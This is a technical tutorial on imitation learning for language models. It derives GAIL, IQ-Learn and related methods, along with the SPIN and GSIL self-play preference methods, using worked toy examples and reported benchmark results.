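They also identified an easy mistake to make when choices come one at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work, and two of them share their first road. Each route should have a probability of one third. If a model values each road only by the best route that continues from it, the two opening roads look equally good, so the separate route gets one half and the others a quarter each. Counting every continuation corrects this. If each route has reward $r$, the shared road has a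 *soft value* of $\log(e^r+e^r)=r+\log2$, and the model takes it two times in three. For text, an opening line has a higher soft value if it can lead to many good emails.

Maximum entropy removes some of the ambiguity in the reward. A reward of zero now predicts the behaviour of the reference model, so it no longer fits every expert. What remains has an exact description. If the expert maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times entropy, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the rewards compatible with the expert's policy are those of the form

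$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount per step, and $f$ can be any function of the state. Over a whole email with no discount, the $f$ terms cancel except for the one at the prompt. Demonstrations therefore settle an email's total reward up to a constant for each prompt, but they can't show which sentence earned it. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), watching one agent is never enough to settle the rest, though suitable data from agents with different discount rates or in different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

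### From a reward to a game

Many versions of inverse reinforcement learning have to solve a reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changes, to find the new optimal policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) identifies the policy this process ends with and introduces a method, GAIL, for training it directly.

Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ measure how often policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. This is the policy's *occupancy measure*, and for whole answers it is simply the probability of each answer. A policy's expected reward is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over states and actions. With $H(\pi)$ for the policy's entropy and $\lambda$ for its weight, the problem is a game between a reward and a policy:

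$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda H(\pi)-\psi(r).$$

The reward player widens the gap between expert and policy, and the policy player closes it. The regulariser $\psi$ is a convex penalty that makes some rewards more expensive than others. Ho and Ermon proved that the players can move in either order without changing the resulting policy. If the reward player moves second, its best reply to a fixed policy earns

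$$\psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)=\max_r\Big\{\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big\}.$$

The policy then minimises this quantity minus its entropy bonus. Learning a reward and optimising it is therefore the same as bringing the policy's occupancy measure close to the expert's, where $\psi$ determines how closeness is measured.

Without a regulariser, the reward player could scale up any difference between the policy and the demonstrations without limit, so the policy would have an infinite loss unless it matched them exactly. Given seven emails, it would have to reproduce only those seven. Older methods restricted the reward much more tightly, to weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features, so it couldn't distinguish between two emails with the same features.

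GAIL's regulariser allows any positive reward but limits the benefit of a large one:

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[r-\log(1-e^{-r})\big].$$

Subtracting it from $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]$ leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-e^{-r})]$, which levels off as the reward on expert behaviour grows. Now write $D=1-e^{-r}$, a number between 0 and 1, so that $-r=\log(1-D)$. Apart from the entropy bonus, the game becomes

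$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

The inner problem is ordinary classification, in which a *discriminator* $D$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the policy.) Generative adversarial networks use the same game to generate images, with a generator in place of the policy.

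### What the discriminator measures

Take one answer that the expert gives with probability $p$ and the model with probability $q$. It contributes $p\log D+q\log(1-D)$ to the discriminator's objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/D=q/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*=\frac{p}{p+q},\qquad \frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\frac pq.$$

| Answer | Expert $p$ | Model $q$ | $D^*$ | $\log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}$ | GAIL reward $-\log(1-D^*)$ |
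|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −1.61 | 0.18 |

The log-odds in the fifth column are $\log3$, $0$ and $-\log5$, the same rewards that turned the reference model into the expert earlier. An ideal classifier therefore recovers the ratio of the expert's probability to the reference model's, even though nobody has observed the expert's probability. Cloning doesn't estimate this ratio, which is needed to compute reverse KL from demonstrations. But seven emails are too few for a good estimate, because a flexible discriminator can memorise them and reject everything else.

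Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus $2\log2$. For the toy prompt, this is $0.250-1.386=-1.136$. If we ignore the entropy bonus, GAIL's policy therefore minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert.

Using the log-odds as the reward changes the divergence, because their average over the model's own answers is minus the reverse KL ($-0.585$ in the example). Ghasemipour and colleagues used this fact to classify adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) as reverse-KL minimisation. *f-IRL* (2020) argues that the original AIRL builds the policy's action probabilities into its discriminator, so the equivalence fails when the expert and policy visit different states. This objection does not apply when a whole answer is one action, because the expert and policy then start from the same prompts.

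### One round of training

In each round of GAIL, the current policy first attempts the task. A gradient step then trains the discriminator to tell these attempts from the demonstrations. Finally, a reinforcement learning step updates the policy towards higher reward, with a limit on KL divergence to stop it from changing too much at once.

On the toy prompt, suppose the discriminator is trained until it is exact, and the policy then maximises GAIL's reward with a KL penalty of $\beta=1$ for moving away from its current version. The best new policy multiplies each probability $q$ by $e^{r}=1/(1-D^*)=(p+q)/q$, which gives $(p+q)/2$ after normalisation. The policy therefore moves halfway to the expert, from $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$ to $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$. In the next round, the ideal discriminator outputs $0.6$, $0.5$ and $0.25$, and the gap halves again. When the policy equals the expert, $D^*$ is one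 half everywhere and every answer gets the same reward. With the log-odds reward, the policy would match the expert after one exact step.

Real training only approximates this. The discriminator sees a finite number of examples, and a neural policy can't adjust each answer's probability separately.

### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. They trained the expert policies by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average scores on some of the tasks; higher is better.

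| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
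| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage over behavioural cloning was largest with few demonstrations, and on the hopper it almost disappeared with 25. But cloning did better on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations on that task, GAIL scored below a random policy, which averaged −43.2. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.4, still well below cloning's.

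Ghasemipour and colleagues later investigated why adversarial methods did so well in control. They concluded that most of the advantage comes from matching the states the expert visits, whereas cloning matches only the expert's choice within each state. This explanation applies only partly to language models. If a whole answer is one action, the only state is the prompt, which the developer supplies. If each token is an action, the states also include partial answers. But cloning already aims to match the expert's distribution over whole answers, and a model that does so also matches the distribution over partial ones.

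GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On the hopper task, it trained for 500 rounds of 50,000 steps each, 25 million in total, to imitate an expert from about 200 recorded steps. Ho and Ermon note that training the expert by reinforcement learning on the true reward had taken a comparable amount of interaction.

### Choosing the regulariser

Because $\psi$ determines the divergence, a designer can choose one by deciding which rewards to permit or penalise. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists several examples. Limiting the reward to a fixed range gives total variation distance. Requiring it to change smoothly between similar states and actions gives the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Penalising its square on expert behaviour gives the chi-squared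 divergence.

The best reward under each restriction is easy to find for the toy prompt because the reward player solves a separate problem for each answer. Both squared penalties in the table are half the average squared reward.

| Restriction on the reward | Divergence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | Total variation | 1 | any | −1 |
| GAIL's regulariser | Jensen-Shannon | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
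| Squared penalty on expert answers | Chi-squared | 0.67 | 0 | −4 |
| Squared penalty on expert and model answers | Chi-squared from the average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | −0.67 |

All four favour A over C, but by very different amounts. A penalty on expert answers alone gives the reward $(p-q)/p$, which has no lower limit. The expert writes the formal letter one time in ten and the model writes it half the time, so its reward is −4. If the expert wrote it one time in a thousand, the reward would be −499. Applying the penalty to the model's answers as well changes the reward to $(p-q)/(p+q)$, which always lies between −1 and 1.

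### Removing the separate reward player

GAIL trains a reward and a policy against each other. Garg and colleagues showed that a single function can do both jobs. A Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on, including a bonus for entropy. With an entropy weight of one, the best policy and the soft value of a state are

$$\pi_Q(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

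$Q$ also equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Every choice of $Q$ therefore specifies a reward and the best policy for that reward. If $Q$ is 2.0 for a token and the next state is worth 1.5, the token's reward is 0.5 without discounting. Substituting both formulas into the game solves the minimisation over policies and leaves only a maximisation over $Q$. Garg and colleagues proved that this objective is concave in $Q$, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The proof does not extend to the weights of a network that represents $Q$.

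For text, the resulting objective has a simple interpretation. Without discounting, the game without its regulariser comes down to the total $r_Q$ of the expert's answer minus the value of the prompt. This subtracts the value of the prompt and of every later state once each, so each value can be paired with the token chosen in that state:

$$\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_1)=\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\log\pi_Q(y\mid x),$$

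where $s_1$ is the prompt and the state after the last token has value zero. This is the cloning objective. What IQ-Learn adds is the penalty on $r_Q$, which ties the value of each half-finished answer to the value of the next. Garg and colleagues' offline version, which never interacts with the environment, has just these two parts. From one demonstration, it matched the expert on a task in which a two-link pendulum swings itself upright.

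When allowed to interact with the environment, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on a humanoid task from a single demonstration, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On the hopper task, its learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. The learned rewards also depended on how the environment behaves, so they may not transfer to a different one.

In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found that IQ-Learn's code differs from its theory. The theory penalises rewards on expert behaviour only, but this was unstable with continuous actions, so Garg and colleagues' code also penalises rewards on the policy's behaviour. Al-Hafez and colleagues showed that this change replaces an unbounded divergence with the bounded one in the last row of the table. It also turns the reward player's problem into least-squares regression, with a target of 1 for expert samples and −1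 for the policy's. For answer A, which the expert writes with probability 0.6 and the model with 0.2, the best fit is $(0.6-0.2)/0.8=0.5$, as in the table.

This change makes the penalty depend on the policy, so the formula for $\pi_Q$ no longer gives the exact best response. LS-IQ trains an additional function to correct for this. It also handles the end of a task explicitly, whereas many adversarial methods in effect assign it a reward of zero. With that default, a policy trained with GAIL can gain simply by keeping the task going, because GAIL's rewards are always positive.

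Both methods still need a policy network when actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints. The sum in $V(s)$ then becomes an integral that the learner can't compute, so both methods train a policy to approximate $\pi_Q$. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it can compute the sum exactly at every token.

### Which mismatch each method controls

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares GAIL, cloning and DAgger by writing the gap between the expert's reward and the learner's in three equivalent ways. In each version, an opponent without access to the true reward looks for a scoring function that maximises the average mismatch per step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mismatch that remains after training and $T$ the number of steps.

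| Method | What it compares | Requirements | Lost reward, at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Rewards over the learner's runs and the expert's | Demonstrations and interaction | $\varepsilon T$ |
| Cloning | Actions in the expert's states | Demonstrations | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| DAgger | Actions in the learner's states | Interaction and an expert who answers questions | $\varepsilon HT$ |

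$H$ is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from any one mistake, much like $u$ in DAgger's original guarantee. DAgger's bound therefore ranges from about as good as GAIL's to as bad as behavioural cloning's.

The three bounds use different versions of $\varepsilon$. For example, a learner on a 100-step path along a cliff might have a 10% chance of falling at the first step and otherwise never err. A fall loses the reward for all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10. In the expert's states, the learner's choices differ from the expert's 10% of the time on one step out of 100, an average of 0.1%, so the cloning bound is $0.001\times100^2=10$. The learner's own runs spend 10% of their steps at the bottom of the cliff, so comparing rewards over whole runs gives a mismatch of 10%, and GAIL's bound is $0.1\times100=10$. This bound grows more slowly with the number of steps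 because its $\varepsilon$ already includes the consequences of the fall.

Reaching the same $\varepsilon$ is therefore harder for GAIL. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which every action leads to a new state, so the possible runs form a tree, as texts do. A method that matches whole runs may have to search among all of them, and their number grows exponentially with length. If a method instead starts from given states, it chooses one token at a time, so its options grow only linearly with length and total 12.8 million for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. This is a worst-case comparison, and a pretrained language model starts far closer to good answers than a random search would.

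The cloning bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given, as Ross and Bagnell's did, so it doesn't conflict with the later result that log-loss cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty. In Swamy and colleagues' control experiments, cloning recovered the expert's performance with enough data, but a method that matched rewards needed far fewer demonstrations on the half-cheetah task.

### The price of interaction

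Behavioural cloning can learn from a file of demonstrations alone, whereas GAIL also has to run the current policy in every round and improve it by reinforcement learning. In their survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list six of seven adversarial methods as learning through interaction, and six of seven cloning methods as learning from fixed data. Training on a physical robot takes time and can break it, and training in a simulator is only as useful as the simulator is accurate.

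Text has no such environment, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat each answer as a single action in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. A developer can collect a model's attempts by running it on the prompts, and can restart from any half-finished email as often as needed. The main requirement is computation, since the model has to generate its own answer one token at a time, whereas it can process all the tokens of a demonstration in parallel. Interaction becomes harder again when an agent needs replies from real users or slow external tools.

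GAIL still needs a reinforcement learning step even when sampling answers takes little compute. The formula behind DPO gives the best new policy for any reward on whole answers, but its normalising constant is infeasible to compute for real text. GAIL therefore has to approach that policy by sampling answers, scoring them with the discriminator and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

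## Training a model to prefer the expert's answer to its own

A demonstration-preference method replaces GAIL's discriminator and its reinforcement learning step with a single preference loss. To use the seven emails in this way, a developer would:

1. take a request and the email its author wrote in reply;
2. have the model answer the same request;
3. mark the author's email as preferred and the model's as rejected;
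4. train the model on the pair with a preference loss such as DPO's;
5. repeat with new answers from the updated model.

The label depends only on whether the expert or the model wrote each answer. SPIN, GSIL, SAPO and DITTO all build their pairs in roughly this way, but they differ in the loss and in where the rejected answers come from.

### What a pair changes that a demonstration does not

A step of behavioural cloning moves the model's parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the expert's answer. With DPO's loss and a rejected answer $y'$, the step is

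$$\beta\,w\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\Big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y')-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big).$$

The second term lowers the probability of an answer the model itself wrote. Cloning has no such term and lowers the probability of other answers only because probabilities must sum to one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) identifies the second term's negative gradient as a key difference between supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

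Suppose the expert answers the request about Thursday's meeting with the two-line note, A, and the model answers with the formal letter, C. Cloning on A would lower the scores of both C and the friendly message, B. Training on the pair raises A's score, lowers C's by the same amount, and leaves B's unchanged. But if the model happens to write B instead, B's score falls by the full amount, although the expert writes B 30% of the time. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) describes the same problem in spreadsheets, where SPIN penalises a formula that adds five cells one by one because the expert used SUM.

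Over many pairs, these mistakes partly cancel. The expert writes A, B and C with probabilities $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$ and the model with $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$, so the pairs come up this often:

| Answers in the pair | First one preferred | Second one preferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.18 | 0.06 | 3 to 1 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 to 1 |
| B and C | 0.15 | 0.03 | 5 to 1 |

In the remaining 26% of cases, the expert and the model give the same answer and the step is zero.

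At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, $w=1/2$. The average step then raises A's score in proportion to $0.6-0.2=0.4$, lowers C's in proportion to 0.4 and leaves B's unchanged. Cloning's average step is the same apart from a constant factor. This holds for any model, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over answers that the model itself samples, so the negative term doesn't affect the average direction of the first step.

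The two methods differ after that. The weight $w$ shrinks for pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and the rejected answers still come from the old version of the model, so the negative term no longer averages to zero. It is still unclear how much that term then contributes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's training into a part that raises preferred answers and a part that lowers rejected ones. The positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards the targets the paper examined, and the negative part had no clear effect of that kind. The paper suggests that the negative part may instead help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

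### SPIN as a game against an earlier copy

SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) comes from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It starts from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. Each iteration is a game between two versions of that model. The *opponent*, $\pi_t$, is the version from the previous iteration, and it answers the prompts in the demonstration set. The *main player* learns to tell the opponent's answers from the expert's.

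The main player begins as a scoring function $f$ that should score the expert's answer higher than the opponent's. Maximising the average gap $f(x,y)-f(x,y')$ would let the scores grow without limit. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, to the gap $z$. The loss is close to zero once the gap is large, so widening the gap further reduces it very little.

The opponent's next policy $\pi$ maximises the average score under $f$ minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_t)$, a penalty for moving away from its current policy $\pi_t$. (Chen and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\beta$.) This is the penalised objective from the derivation of DPO, with $\pi_t$ as the reference model, so the solution is proportional to $\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\beta}$.

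A language model might not be able to represent that solution. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only scores of the form

$$f(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is a language model. The opponent's best reply to this score is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Training the main player therefore also produces the next opponent, and the whole iteration reduces to minimising

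$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E,\;y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\left(1+\exp\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

At the end of the iteration, a copy of the trained model replaces the opponent. In the next iteration, this copy generates new answers to the prompts and serves as the reference model.

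### When the game stops

Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about where this process can stop. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, and that the loss is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss and several others meet these conditions.

- If the opponent already matches the expert, then leaving the model unchanged is a global minimum of the loss, for any $\beta\ge 0$.
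- If the opponent does not match the expert, then there is a value of $\beta$ for which leaving the model unchanged is not a global minimum. The proof shows that every positive $\beta$ below some threshold will do.

The first half follows from symmetry. When both answers come from the same distribution, each pair is equally likely to occur with its labels reversed. If the model's gap is $z$ for one ordering, it is $-z$ for the other. Because the loss is convex, the average of the losses at $z$ and $-z$ can't be lower than the loss at zero.

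For the second half, Chen and colleagues compare keeping the current policy with switching directly to the expert's. For a small $\beta$, switching lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the forward KL plus the reverse KL, which is positive unless the policies agree. On the toy prompt, keeping the current policy gives a loss of 0.693. Switching gives 0.471 with $\beta=1$, 0.551 with $\beta=2$ and 0.696 with $\beta=3$. The last is slightly higher than 0.693, so the threshold for $\beta$ in this example is just under 3.

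The threshold exists only because the proof includes a single alternative. With $\beta=3$, a smaller move towards the expert would still lower the loss. No positive $\beta$ leaves the model stuck if it can make such moves, as it can when each answer's probability is free to vary.

For the logistic loss, a second theorem gives the exact result of an iteration. Take any two answers, such as A and C. The loss on that pair is lowest when the gap between their implicit rewards equals the logarithm of how many times more often A wins than C. The table of pairs gives this ratio as 15 to 1, which is also the ratio of $0.6/0.2$ to $0.1/0.5$. The same holds for every pair, so the best implicit reward for an answer is the log-ratio of the expert's probability to the opponent's, plus a constant. The new policy is then

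$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This explains how SPIN can stop at the expert even though the expert's answer wins every comparison. The expert sometimes writes C and the model sometimes writes A, so C wins one in sixteen of the comparisons between them. For this to happen, the data must include several expert answers to the same prompt, or to prompts that the model treats alike. With only one demonstration per request, the author's email always wins and the model can overshoot.

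The table applies the update rule to the toy prompt, with the probabilities of A, B and C in order.

| | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) |
| After 1 iteration | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.34, 0.26) | (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) |
| After 2 iterations | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) |
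| After 3 iterations | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.55, 0.32, 0.13) | (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) |

Apart from normalisation, each exact iteration multiplies the remaining log-ratio between model and expert by $1-1/\beta$, so the gap shrinks when $\beta$ is above one half and grows when it is below. With $\beta=1$ the model reaches the expert in one iteration, and with $\beta=2$ it approaches gradually. With $\beta=0.5$ it overshoots, returns to where it began and repeats the cycle forever.

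Chen and colleagues conclude from the update rule that SPIN converges to the expert. With exact updates, this is true only when $\beta$ is above one half, and their experiments used $\beta=0.1$ until the last iteration, when they raised it to 5. At 0.1, a single exact update would make the model write A more than 99.99% of the time. Real training stops long before the exact minimum, so the rule predicts the direction of an update better than its size. Near the end of training, the model's answers also come to resemble the expert's, and the difference between them gives little to learn from. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) treats this as a source of instability.

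### How SPIN differs from DPO on human-labelled pairs

With the logistic loss, one iteration of SPIN is the same calculation as DPO. Zeng and colleagues describe the iteration as building a synthetic preference dataset and running DPO on it. SPIN differs from DPO mainly in its data and in the policy that training aims for.

In ordinary DPO, a judge reads both answers and can prefer either one. The judge might prefer the model's version of an email to the one a person sent. SPIN, however, always labels the expert's answer as preferred. Li and colleagues point out that for some prompts the expert's answer may be no better than the model's, or even partly worse, which makes the label misleading.

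DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model to describe how the judge chooses between answers. SPIN has no judge to model, and its logistic loss is just one way to separate two sets of answers. Chen and colleagues' stopping theorem also covers the hinge and exponential losses.

If DPO works as intended, it produces the reference model reweighted by the judge's reward. That policy can write better answers, on average, than either source of answers in the dataset. SPIN instead aims to match the expert's distribution, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed target limits what the model can achieve.

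SPIN also needs repeated rounds of training, whereas DPO can make a single pass over a fixed dataset with a fixed reference model. SPIN's rejected answers show the faults of one version of the model, so they become less informative once training has removed those faults.

### The UltraChat experiments

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN in 2024 on a model with 7 billion parameters, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues, so the model had already trained on the expert's answers. The first iteration used 50,000 pairs, and later ones used 100,000 because they kept the rejected answers from the previous iteration.

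The main measure was the average score on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which include GSM8K (mathematical word problems), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (academic knowledge). In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's replies in conversation from 1 to 10.

| | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
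| One more epoch of cloning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | – |
| SPIN, 1 iteration | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, 2 iterations | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, 3 iterations | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, 4 iterations | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |

SPIN gained five points on average from demonstrations after cloning on them had apparently stopped helping. One more epoch of cloning (a full pass through the data) lowered the starting model's score. In a separate run that began from Mistral-7B, second and third epochs of cloning added less than 1%. More than three quarters of SPIN's total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while MMLU fell by about a point.

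The gains also depended on new rejected answers. When Chen and colleagues trained the first iteration for more epochs, the score levelled off below the second iteration's score. They also compared 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 prompts and found that more prompts helped.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the model learned to admit when it lacked data. Asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. In the UltraChat answer, the assistant first said that it had no current data. After one iteration, the model said the same and gave no percentages. The change did not always last. In an example about the economy of Horsham, the model after three iterations again gave a precise growth forecast, which it attributed to a report by PwC.

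SPIN and DPO started from the same fine-tuned model but trained on different data. DPO used about 62,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had judged. SPIN scored half a point below DPO after one iteration and above it from the second onwards. Running DPO on the GPT-4-judged pairs after SPIN's fourth iteration raised the average score from 63.16 to 64.05, so the two kinds of data can complement each other.

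OpenAI's Turbo models generated the UltraChat dialogues, although Chen and colleagues call the answers human-annotated data. The expert was therefore a stronger language model, and the experiment is closer to distillation than to learning from people. The result supports the claim that training on preference pairs can extract more from a set of demonstrations than further cloning does. It is weaker evidence that a model can improve without help from a stronger one, because a stronger model wrote the demonstrations.

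The experiment also doesn't show which part of SPIN mattered. Unlike extra epochs of cloning, SPIN uses rejected answers, a reference model that limits how far training can go, and a loss that gives less weight to pairs the model already gets right. When other researchers have used SPIN, the gains have not always lasted beyond the first iteration, and Zeng and colleagues saw the MT-Bench score collapse in the second.

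### GSIL: a separate loss for each answer

SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the expert's answer and the model's. It is 0.127 when those rewards are 1 and −1, and also when they are −1 and −3. In the second case, the model has become less likely to write the expert's answer than it was before training.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) observed this in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model*. During SPIN training, the implicit reward of the expert's answers fell below zero while the gap kept widening. Their alternative, generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL), gives each answer its own loss.

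They start from reverse KL between the policy and the expert. Adding and subtracting $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$ turns the task of minimising it into that of maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_t).$$

This is the penalised reward objective again, with $\beta=1$ and the log-ratio of expert to old model as the reward. A classifier trained to separate the two sets of answers can estimate that ratio, as GAIL's discriminator does. Xiao and colleagues then use the language model itself as the classifier, with its implicit reward as the log-odds that an answer came from the expert. The loss is

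$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\gamma\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\Big[\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y')+\gamma\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ uses $\pi_t$ as its reference and $\gamma$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $\gamma=0$, implicit rewards of 1 and −1 give a loss of 0.627, while −1 and −3 give 1.362. GSIL therefore penalises a fall in the expert's answer even when the gap stays the same.

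GSIL scores answers one at a time, so the normalising constant $Z(x)$ does not cancel the way it does in DPO and SPIN. Cancellation is unnecessary when $\beta=1$, because $Z(x)$ then equals one. Multiplying the old policy by the ratio of expert to old policy gives the expert policy, whose probabilities sum to one.

The argument does not extend to other values of $\beta$, although Xiao and colleagues treat $\beta$ as a setting between 0 and 1. On the toy prompt with $\beta=0.5$, the ideal classifier would require the model to give A, B and C probabilities of 1.8, 0.3 and 0.02. No policy can do that because the numbers sum to more than one, so training can only approximate the ideal classifier. SPIN with $\beta=0.5$ rescales the three numbers to sum to one, because only their ratios affect its loss.

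Other classification losses can replace the logistic one, and Xiao and colleagues tried six in total. One of them, KLIEP, uses $-\hat r_\theta$ for the expert's answers and $e^{\hat r_\theta}$ for the model's. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the second part averages to one whatever the policy is, because it adds up the new policy's probabilities, so the loss is the cloning loss plus a constant. Starting from reverse KL therefore doesn't guarantee mode-seeking behaviour, contrary to what Xiao and colleagues suggest. The final loss averages over answers from the expert and the old model, not over answers from the policy in training as reverse KL does.

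Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and ignored the rejected ones.

| | ARC | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.28 | 40.35 | 28.13 | 26.82 | 6.25 |
| SPIN | 57.00 | 53.98 | 28.63 | 31.70 | 6.47 |
| GSIL, logistic loss | 57.76 | 55.43 | 31.84 | 36.58 | 6.89 |

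GSIL's largest advantage over SPIN was in programming and mathematics. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the likelihood of the expert's answers, which matters most when an answer is simply correct. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary that likelihood on its own. The KLIEP version scored 35.97 on HumanEval, nearly as high as the logistic version, so the choice of loss may matter less than scoring each answer separately.

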